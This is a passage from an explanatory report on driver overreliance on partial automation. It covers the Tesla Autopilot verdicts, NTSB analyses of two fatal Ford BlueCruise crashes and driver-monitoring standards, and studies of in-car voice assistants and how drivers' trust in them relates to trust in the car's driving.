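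McGee misunderstood what the car would do, while Huang apparently had the right information and did not act on it. Brown's beliefs are harder to establish because he left no account of that drive. More recent crashes can be even harder to interpret. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in New Jersey that killed Phillip Eastman. Tesla's data show that driver assistance was on, but not what the driver expected of it.

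### How a jury divided the fault

The Benavides family and Angulo sued Tesla over the Key Largo crash. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, finding that the car's design was defective and that the company had failed to warn drivers adequately. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the company's total to $243 million.

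Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible because he had been speeding, with his foot on the accelerator, while he searched for a phone. The company said no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The jury's split of the blame implies that McGee's inattention was the larger cause, but that Tesla could have foreseen it and done more to prevent it. The jury was deciding who should pay, not how much of McGee's trust came from the system's name, the marketing or his own experience.

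Tesla said it did not have some of the crash data, and the plaintiffs hired a hacker who recovered them from a chip in the car. Tesla later said that the data had been on its servers and that it had overlooked them. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately concealed them.

Tesla said it would appeal. In spring 2026, Electrek described a growing number of lawsuits after the verdict. At that time, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was investigating more than 80 incidents involving FSD, in an inquiry covering 2.88 million vehicles. In his letter about sleeping drivers, Krishnamoorthi asked for answers by the end of September 2026.

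### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla tells drivers in the manual that they remain responsible, warns them not to become complacent, and locks them out of the system if they ignore repeated reminders. It also argues that its cars are safer with the technology on. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's figure for the third quarter of 2025 was one crash for every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology in use. Teslas without it crashed about once every 963,000 miles. If the difference were due to the technology, even a driver who trusts it somewhat too much might be safer with it than without it.

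The comparison doesn't establish that, because people drive with and without Autopilot on different roads. Suppose that Teslas without Autopilot crash 0.3 times per million miles on highways and 1.2 times on other roads, and drive a fifth of their miles on highways. They would average one crash every 980,000 miles. If owners used Autopilot only on highways and it had no effect on safety, they would crash once every 3.3 million miles with it on, so Autopilot would look more than three times as safe. These invented numbers don't account for the whole gap that Tesla reports, but drivers may also switch Autopilot off in bad weather or difficult traffic, which would widen the gap. Mueller and colleagues describe the evidence on whether partial automation prevents crashes as mixed.

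Critics' figures can have similar problems. Mukherjee and colleagues cite an analysis by the car-search site iSeeCars, which found that Tesla had the highest fatal crash rate of any brand in its US data for 2018 to 2022 models, at 5.6 per billion miles. This rate covers all driving in Teslas, automated or not, and may partly reflect who buys fast cars and how they drive them.

For overtrust, the more basic problem is that Tesla's figure of one crash in 6.36 million miles measures the car and a supervising driver together. The 43 interventions that one beta tester made in 11 miles would not appear in it, because none of them ended in a crash. An owner who takes the figure as the reliability of the car alone is crediting the car with other drivers' attention, and the figure no longer describes her risk if she falls asleep.

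## Ford BlueCruise: two fatal crashes and the limits of driver monitoring

In February and March 2024, two drivers using Ford's BlueCruise ran into stopped vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. BlueCruise uses a camera to watch the driver's eyes, which should catch much of what a sensor in the steering wheel misses, but in the last five seconds before each crash, the system classed the driver as attentive.

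The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can recommend rules but not impose them. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes from recordings of the cars' speed, the drivers' gaze and the alerts they received. The recordings show in unusual detail how the two drivers monitored their cars, but not what either driver believed the car would do.

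### How the camera decides to issue an alert

BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with automatic lane centring. On limited-access highways that Ford has mapped and approved, drivers may take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph. On most other roads with clear lane markings, they can use a mode that requires a hand on the wheel. Drivers must watch the road in both modes.

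A camera on the steering column follows the driver's head and eyes. Software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the central touchscreen or the footwell. It counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windshield, and starts a timer when the gaze moves anywhere else.

1. After five seconds, the driver gets a message and a chime. If she is looking at the instrument panel, she gets only the message at first, and the chime follows three seconds later.
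2. If she still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration.
3. If that fails too, the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

A 0.2-second glance at the windshield resets the timer, so a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, look up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without triggering an alert, watching the road only 4% of the time.

The driver's attention matters most when there is a stopped vehicle ahead. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not respond to any vehicle its sensors have not detected moving. (NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the threshold at 62 mph.) Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard unnecessarily is dangerous on a fast road. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, can respond to stopped vehicles, but Ford told the NTSB it would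 not expect the current technology to do so at highway speed in the dark.

On a fast highway at night, the driver was therefore the only dependable safeguard. The owner's manual did not specifically say that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph, and many owners seem not to have known. NHTSA reviewed 2,004 reports of problems that had not led to a crash and found a pattern of complaints that the cruise control had failed to respond to a stopped or slow vehicle. The drivers often wrote that they had not expected this and had to brake hard.

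### San Antonio: one second in five

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10. His Mustang Mach-E was in hands-free mode at 74.7 mph, above the limit of 70, and its touchscreen showed directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane ahead. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas legal limit, but the NTSB could not determine why he had stopped. The Ford hit the Honda without braking or swerving, and the Honda's driver died.

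The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for the last 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A woman in a car ahead had seen the Honda in time to change lanes.

The Ford alerted its driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. He was probably already looking away when the Honda came into view, and he kept looking away for about four more seconds.

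The driver still had time to stop at the second alert. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007), which the NTSB cites, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard. With a two-second response and full braking on a dry road, the Ford would have needed about 125 metres to stop. At the speed it was travelling, it covered that distance in 3.7 seconds, and the alert came more than twice that long before the crash. We don't know how long he looked at the road just after the alert, but the camera system recorded his gaze during the last five seconds before the crash.

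| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Duration | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Touchscreen | 1.4 s | 47 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Touchscreen | 1.6 s | 53 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Touchscreen | 1.0 s | 33 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

He watched the road for a total of one second. Each look at the road reset the five-second alert timer before it reached 1.7 seconds, so he received no further alert. His looks at the touchscreen were also all shorter than two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car screens. They would all be acceptable under a rule applied to each glance separately.

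His brief glances at the road gave him little chance to notice that the Honda was stopped. During the first glance, the car would have appeared to grow by only about an eighth. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. That calculation is slightly off, because the look that triggered the first alert must have begun at least 34 seconds before the crash. The recordings show that he looked away for at least 14 of the last 34 seconds, but they don't show where he was looking for most of the rest.

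### Whether he relied on the car too much

The NTSB concluded that the driver's distraction stemmed from overreliance on the automation. It cited his brief looks at the road, the two earlier alerts and signs that he understood the system. He had bought the car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and shown that he knew BlueCruise when he spoke to Ford. He declined an NTSB interview through his lawyer, so his account comes from the police and from notes by Ford's staff, who had an obvious interest in what he said. According to the notes, he said he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

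Overreliance accurately describes his behaviour, because the camera recorded him using the automation without monitoring it properly. At least twice he looked away for five seconds or more, which few people would try while steering by hand. A car at 75 mph covers about 170 metres in five seconds.

It is harder to establish that he looked away because he was relying on the car. People also check navigation screens when they drive manually, and the module that stored data on his glances works only while BlueCruise is on, so investigators had no comparable record of his glances during manual driving. He may have been anxious about finding a charger, but the NTSB could not recover the battery's charge level. It also failed to get records for a second phone found with him.

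Sleepiness is another possibility. In a photograph the camera took two seconds before impact, the driver's left eye appears closed and his right eye half open. But according to the gaze data, he was looking at the touchscreen at that moment, and eyelids drop when people look down. The NTSB found no other evidence of fatigue.

How much he trusted the system is less certain than how much he relied on it. He may have expected the car to brake for anything in its lane, or he may have known that it could miss a stopped vehicle and thought a few seconds' inattention was worth the risk. The NTSB rules out unfamiliarity with the system as a factor, but a driver can be familiar with BlueCruise after 12,000 miles and still not know that it does not respond to stationary vehicles at 75 mph. If he expected it to brake, he made much the same mistake as the drivers on the Volvo test track, except that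 they had been told about the limitation.

### Philadelphia: alcohol, speed and a phone

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving another Mach-E through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone, and both other drivers died. Again, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

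The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol level was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. A blood test also found the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and that she had been going no faster than 64 mph.

The camera system recorded her as looking through the windshield throughout the last five seconds before the impact. But its photograph from two seconds before shows her left hand around a dark, rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system classed his gaze as directed at the windshield every time, whether the phone was upright or sideways. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it can't see an object above the wheel that blocks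 her view of the road.

The NTSB attributes her failure to respond to impairment, speeding and disengagement from driving, with the disengagement due at least partly to overreliance. It infers the overreliance from an alert 26 seconds before the crash and from her probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel, which it interprets as a way to avoid further alerts. That is plausible, but the top of the wheel is also a comfortable place to hold a phone when the car is steering. The object is only partly visible in the photograph, so the NTSB is also inferring that it was a phone.

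Overreliance can't explain why the driver started speeding, because the car was already doing 77 mph shortly before she switched BlueCruise on. She had been in hands-free mode for only 86 seconds when she crashed, too short for her attention to fade through boredom on that trip. She may have grown complacent on earlier trips, but the NTSB could not determine how much she had used the system. Its later statement that unfamiliarity played no part in either crash therefore goes further than its evidence.

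Alcohol could have produced the same result without any particular trust in the car, by slowing her reactions or making her careless about using a phone. According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, she told a state trooper she might have passed out, but her eyes are open in the photograph, which counts against this.

It is easier to estimate how much speed contributed. Given the road's bend and slope, a driver could have seen the Elantra from about 160 metres away. A driver who took two seconds to respond and then braked fully would have needed about 115 metres to stop from 71 mph and about 60 metres from 45 mph, so an attentive driver with a clear view could have stopped from either speed. But a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped cars shortly before, and it may have hidden them for part of that distance. At 45 mph, the Ford's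 driver would have had more than enough time to stop.

BlueCruise made it easier for her to look at a phone at 72 mph because it kept the car in its lane. It also let her set that speed in a 45 mph zone. In this crash, the evidence that she misused the automation is stronger than the evidence that she trusted it too much.

### Why people monitor reliable machines poorly

Laboratory experiments can study how people monitor automation without the alcohol, the phone or the search for a charging station. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave participants three tasks on a simulated flight display. Participants kept a cursor on target by hand, managed fuel by hand, and watched for engine malfunctions missed by an automated system that monitored the gauges and fixed the faults it detected.

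People caught about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low. In another experiment, where monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures even though the reliability was constant.

So the participants could monitor the gauges, but they did it badly when consistent automation seemed to be handling the job and other tasks competed for their attention. In San Antonio, the navigation screen competed for the driver's attention. The automation in the experiment also failed far more often than a modern car does. Even at its more reliable setting, it missed one malfunction in eight. A driver may go for months without seeing her car miss anything, so she has less reason to check.

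Rarity also affects what people notice when they do look. In an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), which the NTSB describes, people watched very short clips of road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed 57% of the hazards, although these were sudden and obvious. In earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues (2019), half of the clips contained a hazard, and people could identify scenes correctly 80% of the time from clips shorter than half a second. A driver who glances up for 0.4 seconds on an empty highway at night is in a situation much more like the 2022 experiment.

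According to the NTSB, several studies on real roads have found that drivers handle phones and in-car screens more with partial automation on than when driving manually, and look away from the road for longer at a time. Drivers tend to switch the automation on when the road is easy, which may account for some of the difference. But a comparison of two generations of one carmaker's system suggests that design matters too. Drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with the newer version, which could steer for longer without interruption.

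People can overtrust a machine without thinking it has a mind. The automation in the 1993 experiment was a set of gauges that reset themselves, and BlueCruise communicated with its drivers through icons, chimes and vibration. The crash records contain no evidence that either driver felt attached to the car.

### Stricter rules for the camera

The NTSB recommended that Ford change the driver monitoring in its new cars to count repeated short glances, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, and issue alerts sooner. It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new Level 2 car. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates car safety, already has similar criteria for its top scores.

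| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Detected when they add up to 10 seconds in 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Counted as looking at the road | Detected as phone use |

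In San Antonio, a three-second limit would have triggered the second alert about 10 seconds before the impact instead of 8, which would have helped only if the driver had then kept his eyes on the road. The rule on repeated glances could have triggered a warning about 8 seconds before the impact, when the two looks away that set off his alerts added up to at least 10 seconds, but he got an alert at that moment anyway. The two-second reset looks more useful, since each of his last three looks at the road lasted less than half a second.

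Drivers could still get round these criteria. As the NTSB summarises them, a driver who repeatedly looked away for 2.9 seconds and then back at the road for two would get no alert, despite looking away almost 60% of the time.

In the United States, IIHS has published its own tests since 2024. They check how accurately a system tracks the head and eyes, whether it notices a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can fool it. Both IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems, so the crashes exposed weaknesses in one of the better systems.

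Ratings are voluntary, but some countries also have binding rules. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, covers Level 2 systems in countries that apply UN vehicle rules, which the United States does not. Cars approved under it must check that the driver is engaged, give increasingly urgent warnings if she isn't, and stop if she doesn't respond. If she repeatedly fails to respond, the system must become unavailable until she restarts the car. The regulation also forbids carmakers from misleading customers about what a system can do.

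Better eye monitoring does not make the car any less likely to miss a stopped vehicle. The NTSB also asked Ford to keep drivers from switching off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise is on, and to limit how far they can exceed the speed limit. Emergency braking was on in both crashes but did not respond, so keeping drivers from switching it off would have made no difference. Limiting speed might have helped in Philadelphia. Ford already had a feature that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise did not require it, and drivers could set it to allow 20 mph over, so the car could have gone through the work zone at 65 mph even with the feature on.

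A US standard that takes effect for most new vehicles in September 2029 will require emergency braking to prevent a collision with a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight and darkness. At higher speeds, up to about 90 mph, the braking system must at least activate. The NTSB calculates that if a car going 74 mph began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. In one study of rear-end collisions, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

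### Replies from Ford and NHTSA

Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations (Skores, in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). The first point is consistent with the NTSB's account, since the cruise control ignored the stopped vehicles as Ford had designed it to. But that design puts a driver who expects the car to brake in the same danger as a malfunction would.

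Ford described BlueCruise as a "convenience feature" before the NTSB's hearing, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). An IIHS study of Nissan and BMW models (Cicchino, 2024), the best comparison the NTSB cites, supports that description. It found that cars with partial automation crashed no less often than similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking.

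In December 2026, Ford reported that drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise (Dnistran, in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). A second generation, due in 2027, will be able to drive from a highway's on-ramp to its off-ramp, still under the driver's supervision (Levin, in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*). A more capable system will give drivers longer stretches with nothing to correct, and that is when people in the experiments monitored worst.

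NHTSA has moved slowly on monitoring standards. The NTSB first asked it to develop them in 2020, after the crash that killed Walter Huang in his Tesla. In July 2025 NHTSA told the NTSB that it had enough expertise to write them without SAE International, which had shown little interest in helping. In April 2026 the agency announced an experiment on how drivers interact with Level 2 cars that monitor them (NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities*). National Law Review reports that NHTSA plans to recruit 48 people and test "contextual" monitoring, which also tracks heart rate, how the car is being handled and whether the driver glances at hazards. A system that checks for such glances might have detected that the Philadelphia driver's eyes were pointed forward but never turned to the stopped cars.

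NHTSA is also investigating whether BlueCruise's response to stationary vehicles is a safety defect. It upgraded that inquiry, which covers about 129,000 Mach-Es, in January 2025. It has since opened another into comma.ai's driver-assistance system, openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people (Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

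Nobody knows how common such crashes are. Carmakers must report them to NHTSA, but only once they learn of them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks afterward, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month afterward, when the NTSB called. By the end of 2025, Ford had reported 35 crashes with partial automation and Tesla 2,439. Tesla's cars automatically send the company much more crash data than Ford's do, so these counts can't show which company's system is safer. The NTSB wants all Level 2 cars to notify their makers of serious crashes and to record what the automation was doing.

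### Whether alerts change what drivers do

Alerts reliably make people look up. The San Antonio driver looked up after both of his alerts, and the Philadelphia driver's eyes were at least pointed at the road three seconds after hers. On the Volvo test track, drivers who got reminders watched the road more, but many still crashed.

Keeping a driver's attention on the road is harder. The NTSB cites a study of everyday driving by Mueller and others (2025), in which drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, a hands-on system, received a first warning for having their hands off the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph. The drivers learned how long they could wait before responding, so escalated warnings became rarer as they gained experience, but they did not become more attentive. Some Autopilot users in the survey of three makers' systems similarly seemed to rely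 on reminders to know when to look up.

The San Antonio driver's short looks at the road, which were just long enough to reset the timer, may have been an adaptation of this kind. But drivers checking a screen tend to glance up every second or two even without a monitoring camera, so the pattern doesn't prove he had learned the rule.

A lockout, which disables the system for the rest of a trip, gives drivers a stronger reason to pay attention than a chime does, but it can work only if the car detects the inattention. It might have deterred the San Antonio driver, who had two alerts within 21 seconds. It would have been less likely to affect a driver with a phone at the top of the wheel, because the camera would have kept classifying her as attentive. A lockout also has to be gradual, because a car that suddenly stopped steering would hand control to a driver who had just been inattentive.

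The NTSB considers it more effective to design automation that keeps the driver involved. It cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on systems that let the driver steer along with the car. Such a system yields to a lighter touch on the wheel and holds the centre of the lane less precisely. Drivers can feel that it is imperfect, and they stay more engaged. But this only works in systems that require hands on the wheel, so it doesn't help with the hands-free driving that BlueCruise subscribers pay for.

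## Voice assistants and characters inside cars

BlueCruise has no character, but a growing number of cars have one that talks. The Chinese carmaker NIO has NOMI, a small round head on the dashboard. MINI has Spike, a cartoon dog, and Mercedes-Benz has the MBUX Virtual Assistant. Hardin writes that all three mostly handle infotainment, including music, phone calls and cabin temperature, though he expects carmakers to extend them to driving. The makers also give them some personality. According to InsideEVs' *'Send Help'*, owners can name the MBUX assistant, and it tries to detect emotion in their voices. BMW markets its assistant as a companion that "gets to know you better every day".

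Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, arrived in US Teslas in summer 2025. At first it mainly answered questions and summarised the news. Later updates let drivers add a stop or change the route by voice, wake the assistant by saying "Hey Grok", and set reminders tied to a place, according to *马斯克：Grok语音控制特斯拉FSD功能将在3个月左右推出* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Since September, subscribers to the SuperGrok Heavy plan have also been able to use it to order coffee, manage their calendars and prepare work documents, according to The News International's *Tesla adds Grok AI assistant to cars for hands-free tasks* (2026).

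Tech Times' *Grok V9 Rolls Into Tesla Cars and X* (2026) describes the version of Grok released in June as an assistant, not Tesla's driving system. But a driver using FSD can change where the car goes by asking Grok for a new stop, though this doesn't change how the car steers or brakes.

Tesla plans to connect Grok more closely to FSD. In June 2026 Musk estimated that drivers could direct FSD through Grok in about three months. In July an owner asked to be able to tell FSD which lane or driveway to use, and Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replied, "Working on it" (IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026)). Tesla had not given a launch date then, and the features that arrived in September were for errands.

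### Three degrees of connection

A character that speaks as the car can be more or less misleading, depending on how much information it has about the separate driving system. Hardin describes three degrees of connection between the character and that system.

An assistant that isn't connected to the driving system can observe what the car does but has to guess why, as a passenger would. LINGO-1, built by the self-driving company Wayve, explains driving in this way, although it has no character. Unlike a passenger's guess, an assistant's can sound like the car explaining itself. The assistant also has no access to the driving system's confidence level, so it may sound sure of a manoeuvre that the system rated as doubtful.

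With a partial connection, the driving system gives the assistant some record of its own workings, such as a map showing which parts of the camera image influenced it most, and the assistant uses this record in its answers. Hardin writes that nobody has yet demonstrated this with a humanlike character.

With a full connection, the assistant is part of the model that drives. This is probably the best way to make its explanations accurate, but it also lets conversation change the driving. A passenger could usefully tell the car where to stop outside a building, but if she complained that it was too cautious, it might start cutting off other drivers. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* cites a study by Stampf and colleagues (2024) that suggests this worry is realistic. Passengers negotiated with a car that used a language model, and favourable ratings of the car were associated with attempts to get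 round its refusal to speed.

Tesla's planned voice control does not fully fit this scheme. Grok would pass the driver's commands to the driving system, but it would not necessarily receive the reasons for the car's actions. A driver whose car turns left when she asks Grok to could easily conclude that Grok also knows why the car braked a minute earlier.

Hardin argues a position and reports no data. He points out that nobody has studied how people react when they learn that the character and the driving system are separate. The nearest evidence is about wording, and comes from the animated-crash experiment by Wallbridge and colleagues. People did not trust the car more when it spoke as "I", but they rated it as somewhat more competent, a difference that fell just short of significance (*p* = .057). Saying "I" may therefore have some effect, but probably not a large one.

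### Whether trust in the conversation carries over to the driving

A driver may have good reason to trust an assistant's restaurant tips but little reason to trust the same car to drive through roadworks. Functional specificity is how closely her trust in each part of the system matches that part's ability. Lee and See describe a counterpart, temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows changes in ability from moment to moment.

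Suppose that in one month an assistant gives a driver 195 good answers out of 200, while the car gets through three of five difficult stretches of road without her help. If she keeps the two records separate, she'll expect to step in on about two difficult stretches in five. If she credits both the answers and the driving to one character, she has seen it succeed 198 times out of 205, or 97% of the time. She would then be badly prepared for the next difficult stretch, even though she had counted every success and failure correctly.

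In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Lu Feng suggests that trust in one of a car's abilities may carry over to others, but stresses that this is still a hypothesis. When one voice gives directions, explains hazards and helps with handovers, those abilities are harder to tell apart. But a driver might enjoy the route suggestions and still refuse to let the car handle a difficult merge. Feng also suggests that a pleasant conversation after the car makes a driving mistake could restore the driver's confidence before anyone has fixed the fault.

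One experiment suggests that good conversation changes how people feel about an assistant more than what they think it can do. *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) compared a ChatGPT-based assistant with a scripted one. Ratings of affective trust, the emotional kind, averaged 3.77 for the ChatGPT assistant and 2.63 for the scripted one. Cognitive trust, which concerns competence and reliability, was nearly the same for both (4.82 and 4.64). If the same holds in self-driving cars, any trust that carries over from the assistant to the car's driving would have to come from warmth toward the assistant, not from a belief that a good talker must be a good driver. However, participants rated only the assistant, not a car that was driving itself.

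Older research on machines with several parts is mostly about how distrust spreads between them. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, review experiments with aircraft gauges and drones in which one faulty component made people trust the working ones less. In one experiment, giving four drones different colours, shapes and sizes did not prevent this. But in early studies that ran over several days with a simulated pasteurisation plant, people's trust in one part could change without affecting their trust in the others. Longer experience may help people tell the parts of a machine apart. For overtrust in a car, confidence would have to spread from a good part to a worse one, and these experiments provide little evidence about that.

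### Giving each system its own voice

If a single voice makes it hard to tell a car's systems apart, using several voices might help. Torggler, Edwards and Wintersberger (2022) tested this idea using, for example, one voice for the driving system and another for infotainment (ADAPT's *New Research Investigates Multi-Agent Speech Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2022)). In a 2023 article based on the same work, Wintersberger describes an experiment in which people supervised a Level 2 car while reading and talking with the assistants. He measured trust with questionnaires and recorded how people monitored the car and drove.

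The separate voices did not improve calibration as he had hoped. Participants already had high functional specificity, and they based their trust in the car mainly on how it drove. This is the most direct evidence against carry-over so far, because participants had a car to supervise and assistants to talk to at the same time. But the original paper came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, so its assistants were probably much less fluent than Grok. If participants found them only moderately impressive, they would have had little confidence in them to carry over to the car.

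Separate voices changed people's trust ratings in a simulated smart home. Lopez and colleagues asked 82 students to adjust the lights in four rooms, either by hand or by delegating to an assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different named voice for each room. All the lights worked perfectly for the first 12 rounds. Over the next 48 rounds, the assistant failed 40% of the time in the living room and never in the other rooms. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

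| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (began to fail) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Other three rooms (always worked) | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, the living room's failures lowered trust only in the living room, but with one voice they also raised trust in the other rooms. Lopez and colleagues conclude that different voices help people keep their trust in each component separate.

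The separate voices didn't necessarily make trust more accurate. The other three rooms never failed, so the students who heard one voice, and trusted those rooms more, were closer to the truth. They also distinguished more sharply between good and bad rooms, by 44 points compared with 18 for the students who heard separate voices. The researchers acknowledge that the students who heard one voice may simply have become better calibrated.

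The groups did not differ significantly in how often students used the assistants, though the averages moved in the same direction as the trust ratings. In the rooms that worked, use rose from 34% to 51% of rounds with one voice and stayed at about 35% with four voices. A lamp that is too dim harms nobody, so the experiment can't show what people would do in a car.

Carmakers could also give each system its own character. In *Embodied Conversational Agent Teams for Trust Calibration in Automated Vehicles*, Premstaller, Kotsios and Wintersberger (2023) drew comic strips of cars whose assistants were organised like the staff of a company or the crew of a spaceship. *Beyond Voice Assistants* (2024) draws on that study to recommend different characters for driving, infotainment and maintenance. But comic strips can only show whether people like the idea, because the people reading them aren't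 supervising a car.

### When the assistant gives wrong information

An assistant that explains the car's actions can help a driver only if its explanations are right. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, tested this with 30 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car. A small humanoid robot told them about events on the road and asked them to take over in situations such as roadworks or fog. Everything it told half the drivers was true, while one in three pieces of information it gave the others was false. Each driver took two trips. On the first, the robot always explained its reasons, and on the second, only if asked.

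Drivers with the inaccurate robot took longer to take over, averaging 2.45 seconds compared with 1.54. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 25 metres in the extra 0.91 seconds. Taylor and colleagues suggest that these drivers were checking the robot's message against the road before acting. Yet their trust ratings were not significantly lower.

On the second trip, drivers with the inaccurate robot were also less likely to obey its requests to take over. On the first trip, when it explained itself every time, they had obeyed as often as the others. Taylor and colleagues conclude that explanations can hide a system's unreliability and so encourage overtrust. That may be true, but everyone had the explaining robot first. By the second trip, the drivers had heard more false statements, which could explain the change just as well. They had also had a chance to learn that refusing was harmless, because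 the car avoided the obstacle by itself. Drivers refused only 9 of 240 requests in the whole experiment.

It is also unclear whether obeying the voice is a sign of trusting the car. A driver who ignores a request to take over distrusts the voice, but she is relying on the automation just when it has reported its limits. If the voice and the driving system are separate, distrusting one can mean relying on the other. Researchers who record only obedience would count her as less trusting than a driver who takes over.

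### Conversation to keep drivers awake

Talking may help most with the sleepiness of a driver who has nothing to do. In *Small Talk, Big Impact*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025) put 40 people with an average age of 57 in a prototype Level 3 car on a closed rural track in Australia. The participants watched videos for about 35 minutes while the car drove, then sat through repeated laps with nothing to do. Near the end, 25 of them talked for two minutes with Zoe, an assistant that used ChatGPT. Its questions included what they could see around them and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 had no conversation. Everyone rated their sleepiness from 1 (least sleepy) to 9 (sleepiest).

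| Average sleepiness | Before the drive | After about 43 minutes | After about 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the conversation | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Without it | 3.1 | 4.1 | 4.7 |

Sleepiness fell by 1.1 points in the group that talked and rose by 0.6 in the group that did not. Nearly everyone interviewed agreed that the voice woke people up, including some who found it boring. On video, the drivers who talked also looked around more.

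The study compared a conversation with nothing, so a song or a chime might have worked as well. Drivers gave their last rating soon after the conversation, and Cockram and colleagues say it is still unknown how long the effect lasts. The car prompted everyone to take over at the end, but the paper does not analyse how well they did it. An earlier simulator study by Mahajan and colleagues offers some evidence on this. Drivers with an assistant that played recorded messages every three minutes were 39% more likely to take over successfully. This is consistent with the experiment with 24 young drivers, who took over more smoothly when they had a conversational assistant.

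These are useful benefits at Level 3. The balance of benefit and risk is different at Level 2, because the driver has to watch the road during the conversation. Some of the Australian participants worried about this, and one pointed out that a driver asked to describe the surroundings might look away from the road. Another touched the steering wheel when Zoe first spoke, then relaxed on realising that it was not a request to take over. If the same voice chats all day and also gives urgent warnings, drivers may become slower to recognise the warnings.

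Grok's newer abilities raise a similar problem for Tesla owners using FSD. A driver can dictate a work document while keeping her eyes on the road, so a camera that tracks her gaze would class her as attentive. Dictating the document might be safer than typing it on her phone, but if she would otherwise have waited until she got home, the assistant has given her another reason to stop thinking about the traffic.

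### Drivers who talk to the car as company

Most of the evidence about people who treat their car as a companion is anecdotal. InsideEVs describes a TikTok video in which a woman films her husband asking their Tesla for advice on a home audio system. She asks whether other people's husbands talk to their cars like a "real person/their bestie". The video suggests that he enjoys talking to the car, but gives no evidence that he watches the road any less because of it.

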